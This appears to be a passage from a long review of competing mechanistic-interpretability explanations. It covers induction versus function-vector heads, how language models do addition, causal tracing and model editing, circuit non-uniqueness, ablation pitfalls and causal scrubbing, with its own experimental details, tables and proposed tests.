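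The 2022 result about token loss in small models and the 2025 result about accuracy in larger ones are therefore compatible. The conflict is over the broader claim that induction heads are the main mechanism by which large models learn tasks from examples. If that claim were true, removing induction heads should lower accuracy more than removing random heads, even if the function-vector heads stay, but it did not. The test could distinguish between the two explanations, although only one side ran it. Yin and Steinhardt thank Nanda, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, for feedback, but mention no predictions that he or his co-authors agreed to beforehand.

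Induction heads may still matter during training. In seven models from the Pythia family, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, and many had scored high on induction earlier. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the network learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Testing this would require removing induction heads during training, as they suggest, rather than ablating them in the finished model.

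Later papers have done more to complicate the choice between the two accounts than to settle it. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, still describe induction heads as particularly important, but they study two-layer transformers, where the 2025 comparison gives little reason to doubt their importance. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) tests models on addition prompts whose example answers are one too high, so the model has to learn to add the numbers and then add 1. The heads that produce the extra +1 work together like induction heads, but pass on a function instead of a token. They are separate from the function-vector heads, so neither of the original accounts covers them.

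The category of function-vector heads may need splitting. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected candidate heads in three Pythia models by how strongly they responded to the answers in the examples, and found that some of them oppose the correct prediction, so a head can be sensitive to the task without helping with it. The vector also has more than one definition. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) computes one for every prompt, whereas earlier work averaged over many prompts. Anyone making a prediction about "the function vector" would have to say which definition they mean.

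### Three accounts of addition

The dispute over addition concerns how language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" or "36 + 59 =" without writing out any working. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) proposed that models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many MLP neurons each respond to a simple pattern and slightly raise the logits of answers that fit it. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to an even first number, or to numbers in a certain range. No single neuron determines that 226 − 68 is 158, but their combined effect gives 158 the highest logit.

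The team first used activation patching to find a circuit that kept 96% of the full model's performance, on a measure based on the right answer's logit. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each later layer were enough for the model to answer correctly. The team then compared the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts that fitted each pattern, and counted the neuron as a heuristic if the two sets overlapped by more than 60%. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons passed this test. The researchers identified the patterns by inspecting the activations themselves, which they list as a possible source of bias.

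Removing all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on matching prompts by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. Removing neurons from several patterns that matched a prompt lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from patterns that did not match.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argued that language models do use an algorithm to add. On their account, a model represents a number *a* by nine values: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The pair with T = 10 places numbers on a circle with ten positions, so that 7, 17 and 27 coincide. The circles, combined with the straight line given by *a* itself, form what the researchers call a generalised helix. The model then adds two numbers using a version of the clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues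 had proposed for small networks.

They worked out the steps for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers' helices to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert that helix into the answer.

To test the first part, the team ran the model on a problem with a different first number and then patched in the fitted helix for the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they patched in the real activation. A general-purpose summary with nine dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. When they also patched the last token, the helix for the sum did better in some layers than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions.

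However, they could not determine how the MLPs turn two helices into one. They suspected that the MLPs use trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but did not isolate this calculation in the model. The matrix account of permutation networks also left its multiplication step unexplained.

The third account comes from Anthropic, which studied its model Claude in 2025 using attribution graphs, diagrams of how a model's features influence one another on a particular prompt. According to a newsletter summary, *Language model mysteries revealed*, Claude uses parallel paths for mental arithmetic. A review of Anthropic's paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describes features that act like entries in a lookup table. One is active when the inputs end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. According to the newsletter, these methods capture only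 part of the model's computation.

### How far the accounts of addition conflict

The same neuron can fit both the "heuristics" and the "trigonometry" descriptions, though they sound incompatible. If a neuron is active whenever the answer ends in 5, Nikankin and colleagues would count it as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads the circle with T = 10. A feature for 6 and 9 could likewise be one of the parts a network uses to build an approximate rotation.

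The two papers also differ in the tasks and models they studied. Nikankin and colleagues studied four operations and regard periodic features like those in the helix as only part of the mechanism. Some of Kantamneni and Tegmark's own results support this view, since the helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. Both teams examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but Nikankin and colleagues' detailed results are for Llama3-8B, while Kantamneni and Tegmark's are for GPT-J. The evidence for a helix of the sum was weaker in Llama3.1-8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model likely uses a modified algorithm, partly because of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues had found in Llama3-8B.

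For addition in GPT-J, it remains unclear whether the middle layers assemble a representation of the sum that the later layers use, or whether many neurons support the answer independently. The published ablations do not settle this. Removing neurons that respond to answers between 150 and 180 should harm those answers on either account. Removing the helix from the first number's activations did about as much damage as removing those activations altogether, but independent heuristics would also need to receive the number in some form.

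The following experiments should separate each pair of accounts better:

| Accounts | Experiment | Predictions | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristics and clock | After layer 18 of GPT-J, overwrite only the part of the last token's activations that encodes the sum, using another sum's value | Clock: the model gives the other sum. Heuristics: later neurons that respond to the original numbers still support the old answer, so the result varies with those numbers | Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the whole activation, including anything that heuristics might use |
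| Clock and parallel paths | Ablate a feature for inputs ending in 6 and 9 | Lookup table: 36 + 59 suffers, but 35 + 59 does not. Clock: the damage fades gradually across neighbouring digits | Neither addition paper reports one, and Anthropic found the feature in a different model |
| Heuristics and parallel paths | Ablate everything that promotes a particular last digit | Separate paths for last digit and rough size: the answer has the right size but the wrong last digit. Heuristics: errors of many sizes | Nikankin and colleagues removed heuristics by type and measured accuracy, which does not show what the wrong answers were |

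The first test is the most useful, but defenders of the heuristics account would have to make it more specific before committing to a prediction. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 needs information about the answer. If it gets this from a sum computed in earlier layers, the two accounts agree. The test of the lookup table is weaker because waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 can add up to a fairly sharp peak, so the damage under the clock account might be almost as narrow.

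GPT-J's ordinary mistakes hint that separate paths may supply the tens and the last digit. When it answers with a wrong number, the number is exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 27.9%, so the last digit is usually right even when the tens are wrong. But Kantamneni and Tegmark can explain this too, because the model's logits rise and fall with a period of 10, which favours answers 10 away from the right one. They checked whether the model was failing to carry the 1 and found no sign of it.

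### Where a model keeps a fact and where one can change it

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, in 2022 to find out where a model stores facts. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, which drops to 0.001 when the experimenter adds random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle". The experimenter then restores the original activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and measures how far the probability recovers.

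On average, the largest effects appeared in fairly early MLP layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers store facts, and built an editing method called ROME that changes the weights of one such layer. ROME can make GPT-J claim that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. The method works well, which seemed to confirm that these layers store facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this reasoning on 652 individual facts that GPT-J knew. Causal tracing placed many of them outside the layers that people usually edit, for example in layers 16 to 20. If it shows where to edit, those facts should be easier to change in the later layers. The team measured an edit's success as the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

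rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. They compared this with the tracing effect for the same fact and layer. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

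ROME's high scores may have left little variation for the tracing effect to explain. ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so facts differed little in how easily it could change them. Hase and colleagues partly addressed this by trying other measures of success, three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for the tracing effect to explain, but the tracing effect still explained at most a further 3.2 percentage points.

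The relationship was strongest for a task they designed to resemble causal tracing, in which they edited the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject. When they edited by ordinary training in this task, the tracing effect added about 3 points, which was statistically significant but of little use for choosing a layer.

Causal tracing survived this test as a method for finding where *activations* carry information, but the test contradicted the inference that changing the *weights* at the same place is the best way to change the answer. Nor does a successful edit show that the fact was stored where the edit was made. An edit to layer 21 cannot affect what the model computes in layers 1 to 20, so if the original fact was present there, it is still present after the edit and the later layer has merely overridden it. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store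 a given fact and that only some happen to do so, but they did not test this explanation.

Meng and colleagues had compared the average tracing effect in each layer with the average success of edits there. This hid the problem, because both averages can be high in the early layers even if neither measure predicts the other for a particular fact. Causal tracing did correctly indicate, on average, which token to edit, since ROME works better at the last token of the subject, where the tracing effects are strong, than at other tokens.

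Hase and colleagues thank two of the tracing researchers, Meng and his co-author Bau, for discussing both the methods and the conclusions. The distinction between kinds of claim still matters. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade evidence about features on a scale from a feature's presence in the activations to an explanation of the computation. For facts, the 2023 result suggests that advice on where to intervene needs separate evidence, even when an intervention has already shown where the information is.

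### Which disagreements are real

The three disputes contain several kinds of disagreement, sometimes within the same pair of papers:

| Kind | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Different behaviours | Heuristics for four arithmetic operations, against a helix tested mainly on addition; where activations carry a fact, against where an edit changes the answer |
| Different metrics | Induction heads for the token-loss difference, against function-vector heads for accuracy on tasks |
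| Partial accounts | Neurons that respond to simple patterns, against the periodic representations they may read; induction heads early in training, against function-vector heads later |
| Real conflict | Whether large models need induction heads to learn tasks from examples; whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it; whether GPT-J's later layers read a finished sum |

The experimental evidence is against induction heads in the first of the real conflicts and against causal tracing in the second, at least for the models and methods that the two teams tried. The third is still open and would be convenient to settle with an adversarial test. Both teams in that dispute have worked with GPT-J, whose weights are public, and Kantamneni and Tegmark report that reproducing all their experiments takes two days on a single graphics processor. The two sides would mainly have to agree on which prompts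 to use and which activations count as the representation of the sum. Nikankin and colleagues used bare sums, while Kantamneni and Tegmark added an instruction to output only a number.

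## Why can rival explanations survive the same experiments?

Even if the two teams that disagree about addition in GPT-J settled on the same prompts and the same representation of the sum, their experiment might not rule out either account. Several explanations may fit every result the test can produce. The result may also be interpreted in more than one way, because ablating or patching a component can do more to a network than remove or insert one piece of information.

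### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied the first problem in networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate circuit. One network, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Fully explaining the network means identifying which gates it uses and which neurons compute them.

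Some researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. To imitate this approach, the team ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections deleted, and kept those that got every XOR answer right. For each neuron in these circuits, they looked for a way to read part of its activation range as 0 and the rest as 1, so that the neuron acted as a logic gate on the neurons before it. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 interpretations in total.

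Other researchers pick an algorithm first and then try to locate it in the network. One team took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could stand for their intermediate gates. They tested each match with interchange interventions, in which they changed a gate's value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. After removing redundant variants, they had 159 matches for which the outputs agreed every time, including some for each algorithm.

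Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, though these layers were as narrow as those of the XOR network.

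Most of the 85 circuits are not strictly rivals. If two researchers each claim only that their circuit can compute XOR on its own, both are right. They conflict if each claims that the network uses their circuit, but running a circuit in isolation does not test that claim. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because the experimenters intervened on the whole network and two different algorithms still passed.

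Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues also consider whether uniqueness matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that works. That position is sensible, but it leaves unresolved the dispute between two teams that propose different algorithms.

### Counting alternatives in language models

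Although nobody can list every circuit in a language model, researchers can test every subset of a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026) did this in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, after the company Goodfire had changed the model Qwen3-32B's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons.

Yavuz used three smaller models and questions that take two steps to answer, where the first step gives an intermediate answer such as Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and overwrote them with the values they take when the model answers only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then scored the intermediate answer higher than the final one. Overwriting 12 random neurons never had this effect.

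Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* question, four of the neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the preference on their own. One team could report the first subset as the source of the answer and another team the second, and both would have a successful intervention as evidence.

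Such alternatives were more common when the model had only a weak preference for the right answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had a strong one (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the line between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, and so calls this finding exploratory. The separate subsets passed a test that compared only two logits, and Yavuz did not check what the models would write.

### What formal guarantees cover

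Some recent work offers mathematical guarantees about interpretations. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the problem that a few different example prompts can produce a different circuit. Their method deletes each example with probability p, runs a circuit-finding algorithm on the rest and repeats this many times. A component is certified as part of the circuit if the algorithm includes it with a probability above a threshold τ, and certified as outside if the algorithm excludes it that reliably. The method leaves all other components undecided. With high confidence, the certified decisions then stay the same after any combination of up to r additions, deletions or substitutions in the examples, where

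r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

For example, if p and τ are both 0.9, r is 4. On IOI and two other tasks in GPT-2 small, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. But the guarantee covers stability, not uniqueness, so two circuit-finding algorithms could each produce a certified circuit and the two circuits could differ.

A second guarantee concerns explanations based on sparse autoencoders or on transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer using features that are easier to interpret. Such an explanation describes a stand-in for part of the model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves layer-by-layer upper limits on how far the stand-in can depart from the original across a whole range of paraphrases. In GPT-2, the limits were higher in later layers. The largest departures the researchers could produce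 were also larger there, so the increase was not just due to a loose proof.

They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym could change most of the features an auditor would read. In the worst layer of GPT-2, the 20 most active autoencoder features before and after the replacement overlapped by only 27% (shared features as a percentage of all features on either list). Some of this instability comes from the model itself, which predicted a different next token after 21% of these replacements. Retraining the autoencoder lowered the proven limit by about 90%, but only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to survive a paraphrase. A tight limit would make it harder to blame a failed prediction on the stand-in, but it would not show which of two explanations is right if both use the same features.

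### Three ablations, different answers

Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a circuit's faithfulness score depends on the type of ablation, according to *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026). *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work for the point that a good average score can hide failures on individual inputs.

Yavuz found an extreme example in Qwen3-0.6B, where the evidence that 12 selected neurons help the model recall capitals depended on what replaced the neurons' values. When the model chose between two options for a country's capital, setting these neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect carried over to rephrased questions and to ten new ones. But replacing the selected neurons' values with an average, or with their values on other capital questions, left the lead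 almost unchanged.

This happened because these neurons have nearly the same value on every question. They typically differed from their average by 0.12, while their typical magnitude was 2.53, so zero was about 20 times as far away as a normal fluctuation. The model relied on a constant signal, and zero ablation put it in a state that none of the questions produced. A team that used zero ablation might wrongly conclude that the neurons supply the capital, while a team that used resampling might wrongly conclude that they do nothing.

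Resampling has a different weakness, because it inserts information about another input. In the two-step questions, overwriting the selected neurons with values from an unrelated question reduced the right answer's lead by 85% to 92%. So part of the apparent effect of inserting "Simba" came from disrupting "Scar", which values from almost any other question could do.

Dhawan compared several kinds of replacement in flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring follows a connectome, a map of the connections in the animal's brain. The model has only 604 types of connection, so Dhawan could intervene on every one. Dhawan replaced each connection's current with zero, an average, or the current from another behaviour, and measured the connection's importance by the share of the model's motion signal that disappeared. In the main experiment, an average of only 6.6 connections ranked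 among the 20 most important under all three replacements.

Researchers with larger networks often estimate such effects from gradients instead of intervening on every connection. In flyvis, the measured effects of mean ablation had a rank correlation of 0.872 with estimates designed for mean ablation, but only 0.126 with estimates designed for zero ablation. The mismatch mattered less for finding the most important connections. The top 20 from the zero-ablation estimates included about 10 of the true top 20, compared with 13 for the mean-ablation estimates.

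Mean ablation can also fail to remove the information it is meant to remove. When Dhawan averaged each connection's current over the same film clip shown to the model, the average still depended on the clip. A search for small circuits then seemed to succeed in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections, but only three of these circuits contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output. The replaced connections had supplied the missing information. Dhawan's main results therefore use averages from other clips.

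### When other components take over

An ablation can also have little effect because other components take over, as the Backup Name Movers do in the IOI circuit. Researchers call this self-repair, and McGrath and colleagues called it the Hydra effect in 2023.

An experimenter can measure self-repair by ablating the same component in two runs, first with all later components held at their normal values and then with them free to respond. In the invented IOI example, head K takes over from head H on the standby account but not on the sole-source account. Ablating H with K and the other later components held fixed lowers Mary's lead from 3.5 to 1.5 on both accounts. When those components are free to respond, the lead is 1.5 on the sole-source account but 2.9 on the standby account. The difference between the runs measures the self-repair, which is 0 on the sole-source account and 1.4 on the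 standby account.

Conversely, an inserted value may activate a route that the network does not normally use. Lin and Liu list the absence of such "dormant parallel circuits" among the assumptions behind activation patching. If the assumption is false, a successful patch shows one way the network can be made to produce the behaviour, which may not be the way it usually does.

### Excuses and the controls that test them

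After a failed prediction, the defender of an explanation can appeal to any of these problems. The excuse may even be correct, so the other side should not simply reject it. A control can test it:

| Result that contradicts the explanation | Excuse | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating a supposedly essential component does nothing | Backup components took over | Hold later components at their normal values, then ablate the suspected backups too |
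| Zeroing a supposedly irrelevant component does damage | Zero is an abnormal value | Use the component's values on other inputs from the same task |
| Mean ablation does nothing | The average still carried the information | Compute the average from inputs that do not share that information |
| Patching a site that should not matter changes the answer | The patch caused a general disruption | Patch in values from an unrelated input |
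| Ablating an autoencoder feature does nothing | The feature does not describe the model accurately | Measure the autoencoder's error on these inputs and restore what it leaves out |
| A different circuit also reproduces the behaviour | Both circuits carry out the same computation | Test each circuit on the inputs used to find the other, and swap activations between those inputs |

These controls work best if both sides choose them before the experiment. With the 12 neurons for capitals, a defender who picked the ablation afterwards could report an effect of either 27% or roughly zero.

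It would help if authors stated their assumptions, as Lin and Liu recommend. Lin and Liu also ask authors to say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, test at least one assumption, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. Activation patching's assumptions include that the chosen components account for every causal route and that the metric captures the property of interest. Sparse autoencoders' assumptions include that the features are the model's own units and do not split into smaller ones. A team can blame any of its assumptions when an experiment contradicts its explanation, so if it lists them beforehand, its rivals know which controls to run.

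The rule comes from economics, where authors are expected to state the assumptions under which their data support a causal claim. Lin and Liu read ten interpretability papers closely. Five used a measure such as faithfulness as causal evidence without separately stating their assumptions, and three more did so in part. In the larger sample of 30 papers, two coders agreed only 57% of the time on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu take the low agreement as a sign that such statements are hard to find, though the coding rule may also have been too vague.

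### Different circuits, one computation

Many of these circuits may be different descriptions of one mechanism rather than rivals. Bayat Makou and colleagues give the best evidence for this view. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model reads five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four levels of frequency and a mixture. They ran a circuit-finding algorithm three times for each model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

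In the largest model, two circuits for different levels of word frequency shared an average of 36.6% of their combined connections, and two circuits for the same level shared only 38.5%. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search. Someone who had found only one circuit per level would have missed this, and might have concluded that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

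The team then tested whether the differences mattered. They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on words from that condition and by 73 points on words from the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. Interchange interventions gave consistent results. When the team copied activations at the last position from a sequence of rare words into one of common words, or the reverse, the model produced the source sequence's target at least 94% of the time.

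A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. To check that theirs could, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components, and their procedure detected the difference. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models gave results similar to those for copying.

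One reason flawed circuits pass tests is that most studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including connections that the algorithm rejected. In the largest model tested, this looser test raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. An incomplete circuit can therefore look nearly perfect, and two incomplete circuits can look equally good.

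The evidence for a single mechanism is less complete under other ablations. With mean ablation, the extra connections in the largest model helped the other conditions only 66% as much as their own condition, compared with 97% under resampling. The team reports that this advantage for the connections' own condition was not statistically significant. However, relative to the variation between circuits, it was larger than under resampling in each of the three largest models, so it is harder to dismiss as an artefact of resampling. The study also did not examine differences between token positions or between features inside one component.

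The reply works well against the claim that circuits with different connections must be different mechanisms. It does not cover the XOR network, in which two different algorithms passed the same interventions. Nor does it cover the dispute over whether small networks multiply matrices or compare cosets, because those teams disagreed about what the parts compute.

### When two interpretations count as the same

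Deciding whether two descriptions differ in substance requires a criterion for equivalence. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the sole-source and standby accounts of IOI differ, because a network without head K could implement the first but not the second.

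They turned the idea into a test, called Congruity, of whether two networks share an interpretation, even if nobody knows what it is. The test creates variants of each network by altering components that do not belong to its circuit. For each network, it then checks whether the internal representations are at least as close to those of its own variant as to those of the other network. If both networks implement the same interpretation, the answer should be yes about half the time. With s yes answers in n rounds of two comparisons, the score is

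1 − |s/n − 1|

If every answer is yes, s/n is 2 and the score is 0. If half the answers are yes, s/n and the score are both 1.

Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 across all pairs of sorting networks and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. On IOI, the average scores within the GPT-2 and Pythia families were far higher than the average of 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

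The score has weaknesses as a way to settle disputes. It would also be 1 if one network always gave a yes and the other always a no, which could happen if the first network's variants were all alike and the second's varied widely. For a real language model, the test requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, and rival teams may disagree about that. The test also compares two networks, while rival explanations are about the same one.

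The underlying criterion is more useful to rival teams. They could try to build a small network that implements one account but not the other, much as Sun and Toneva wrote theirs by hand. Any intervention that distinguishes this network from one that implements both accounts is a candidate for the real test. If the teams can show that no network implements either account without the other, the accounts are equivalent by this standard and there is nothing left to test.

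## How does causal scrubbing test an explanation, and can it choose between two?

Causal scrubbing derives its interventions from the explanation under test, so researchers don't have to design them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the method in December 2022. The experimenter replaces as many of the network's activations as the explanation allows with others that should be equivalent if the explanation is correct, then checks whether the network still performs the task. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a draft of the work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out that ordinary ablations mostly test which components matter, not what information each one processes. Causal scrubbing tests both and gives a single score for the whole explanation. That score depends on how detailed the explanation is as well as how accurate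 it is, which complicates comparisons between rival explanations.

### From an explanation to a hypothesis

In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a formal hypothesis has three parts:

- G is a graph of the network's computation. Each node is a calculation, and the arrows show which results feed into which. It includes the calculation of the loss.
- I is a simpler graph, the interpretation, with nodes such as "is the first number greater than 3?"
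- c is a mapping that assigns each node of I to a node of G. Wherever I has an arrow, G must have the corresponding arrow.

Any part of G without a counterpart in I is, according to the hypothesis, unimportant for the behaviour.

The mapping does not specify which activation stands for "yes" and which for "no". The experimenter uses I only to decide which inputs count as equivalent. Unlike in interchange interventions, the experimenter never compares the network's output with the output of I. Labelling a node "greater than 3" therefore results in the same test as labelling it "3 or less".

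### The algorithm

The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random and keep its correct answer for scoring. Start at the output node.
2. Look at the current node's parents, the nodes that feed directly into it. A parent is important if the interpretation has a matching arrow.
3. For each important parent, draw a new input on which its counterpart in I has the same value as on the current input. Move to that parent and repeat the procedure from step 2 with the new input.
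4. For the unimportant parents, draw one input from the whole dataset and use the activations they have on it.
5. Calculate the current node from these replaced values and pass the result on.

The experimenter repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the loss.

Under the hypothesis, an important parent carries one piece of information, so its replacement has to preserve only that piece, while an unimportant parent carries nothing relevant, so its replacement can come from any input. All the unimportant parents of a node share one random input because otherwise the score would depend on whether a researcher had drawn a layer of eight attention heads as one node or as eight.

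The algorithm visits a node once for every path from it to the output, so in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

### A small example

In an example adapted from one of Redwood's, a network receives three numbers from 0 to 7 and answers "yes" if the first or the second is greater than 3, and "no" otherwise. Its nodes A, B and C each read all three numbers, and node D combines their results into the answer. According to the hypothesis, A checks the first number, B checks the second, D answers "yes" if either check succeeds, and C does nothing useful.

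Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "yes":

- For D, the algorithm draws another input with the answer "yes", say (7, 0, 4). On this input, A's check succeeds and B's fails.
- For A, it draws an input whose first number is greater than 3, say (6, 1, 2). Only the 6 matters to A, so the other two numbers come from a random input, and A reads (6, 7, 3).
- For B, it draws an input whose second number is 3 or less, say (2, 3, 5). Only the 3 matters to B, which ends up reading (4, 3, 6).
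- C reads a random input, say (1, 7, 5).

D now combines results from three unrelated inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network still answers "yes".

### The share of loss recovered

An appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* defines the score by comparing the loss after scrubbing with two baselines:

share recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the untouched network. To get L_shuffled, the experimenter pairs the network's outputs with the answers to other, randomly chosen inputs. The score is 100% if scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged and 0% if it raises the loss as much as shuffling does. It can fall outside this range.

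If the loss is the error rate, the hypothesis above scores 100% in the small example. A rival hypothesis might be that only A matters and the network checks just the first number. Scrubbing then leaves the answer right whenever the first number is greater than 3. In the other half of cases, the answer depends on B's random input and is wrong half the time. The error rate is therefore 25%, compared with 37.5% for shuffled answers, so the rival scores (37.5 − 25)/37.5, or about 33%.

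### Balanced parentheses

Redwood first applied the method to a transformer with three layers of two attention heads. It receives up to 40 parentheses and decides whether they are balanced, as in "(())" but not "())(". The team had already studied this network and believed that one head checks the nesting depth at every position, while two others check whether there are as many opening as closing parentheses. They then tested increasingly detailed versions of this account:

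| Hypothesis | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Two heads compare the counts, and a third checks the nesting depth | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the sequence starts with "(" | 93% |
| Adds where these two heads get their information | 88% |
| Instead adds that the third head checks each position separately | 77% |
| The same, with a better description of an earlier head's attention | 84% |
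| Combines both detailed parts | 72% |

The 77% score led the researchers to revise their explanation. After scrubbing, the network classified too many balanced sequences as unbalanced, since a false alarm at any one position was enough to change its answer. The researchers had assumed that an earlier head spread its attention evenly over the current and later positions, but it also gave some weight to earlier ones. Correcting this raised the score to 84%. The improvement from 88% to 93% came instead from plotting what individual heads contributed. The researchers acknowledged that they would not have learned from the 88% score alone that anything was missing.

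The final 72% overstates the explanation's success because it is measured against shuffled answers, a weak baseline. The scrubbed network had a loss of 1.22, compared with 0.0003 for the original and 4.30 for shuffled answers. About 26% of the sequences were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave that probability would have a loss of about 0.57. Against that baseline, the share recovered would be negative. The researchers conceded that they should have reported this comparison, but still considered the result meaningful. They wanted to explain the network's particular guesses, which it makes so confidently that each error adds a lot to the loss.

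### Induction heads

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes the second application, to a language model with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position to determine where to attend, then copies a value from there. In the usual account of induction, a first-layer head adds information about the previous token to each position, so that the induction head can find the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. The induction head's queries and values should then depend only on the token at their own position, and its keys only on the first-layer head that attends to the previous token.

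The team used text that ended in tokens for which induction tends to help. They also used a different baseline from the one in the parentheses experiment. Here 0% is the loss when the induction heads run on an unrelated text (0.213), and 100% is the original loss (0.160). They scrubbed the inputs to queries, keys and values separately and then all at once:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
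|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds what all first-layer heads pass on through their average attention to the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Last three tokens again, but for queries treats three of those heads as always attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

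Low scores for queries prompted most of the revisions. The team first suspected that the induction heads also used information from other first-layer heads, and then that the induction heads responded more strongly when two tokens in a row matched. The team also noticed that three first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. Averaging their attention over many texts hides this, so the team stopped scrubbing them, which raised the score to 91%. But this hypothesis left the four heads largely unexplained, so the team preferred its final hypothesis, which scored five points lower but included a specific claim about three of them.

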